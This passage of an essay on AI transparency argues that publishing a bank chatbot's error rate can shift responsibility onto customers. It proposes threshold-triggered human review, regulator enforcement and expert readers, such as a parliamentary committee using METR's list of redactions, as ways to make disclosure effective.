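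People may understand a public display about an AI system and still be unable to act on it. Suppose a bank publishes that its chatbot gets two in five disputed payments wrong. A customer with a disputed payment may have no other way to reach the bank, and changing banks won't recover the money. Worse, the bank can now answer a complaint by pointing out that the error rate was on its website, which shifts responsibility to the customer, who has the least power to do anything about the errors.

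One remedy is to have the display trigger an action that protects people even if they never look at it. For example, the bank could commit to sending every disputed payment to a human whenever the published error rate exceeds 5%, and a regulator could enforce that commitment. The MPs' proposal for Britain includes a regulator that could require independent verification of safety claims and suspend services whose risks nobody can control.

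Disclosure can also work through a few readers with time and influence. Hardly any member of the public will have studied METR's list of redactions, but because METR published the list, a parliamentary committee knew that evidence was missing and which company to ask for it.
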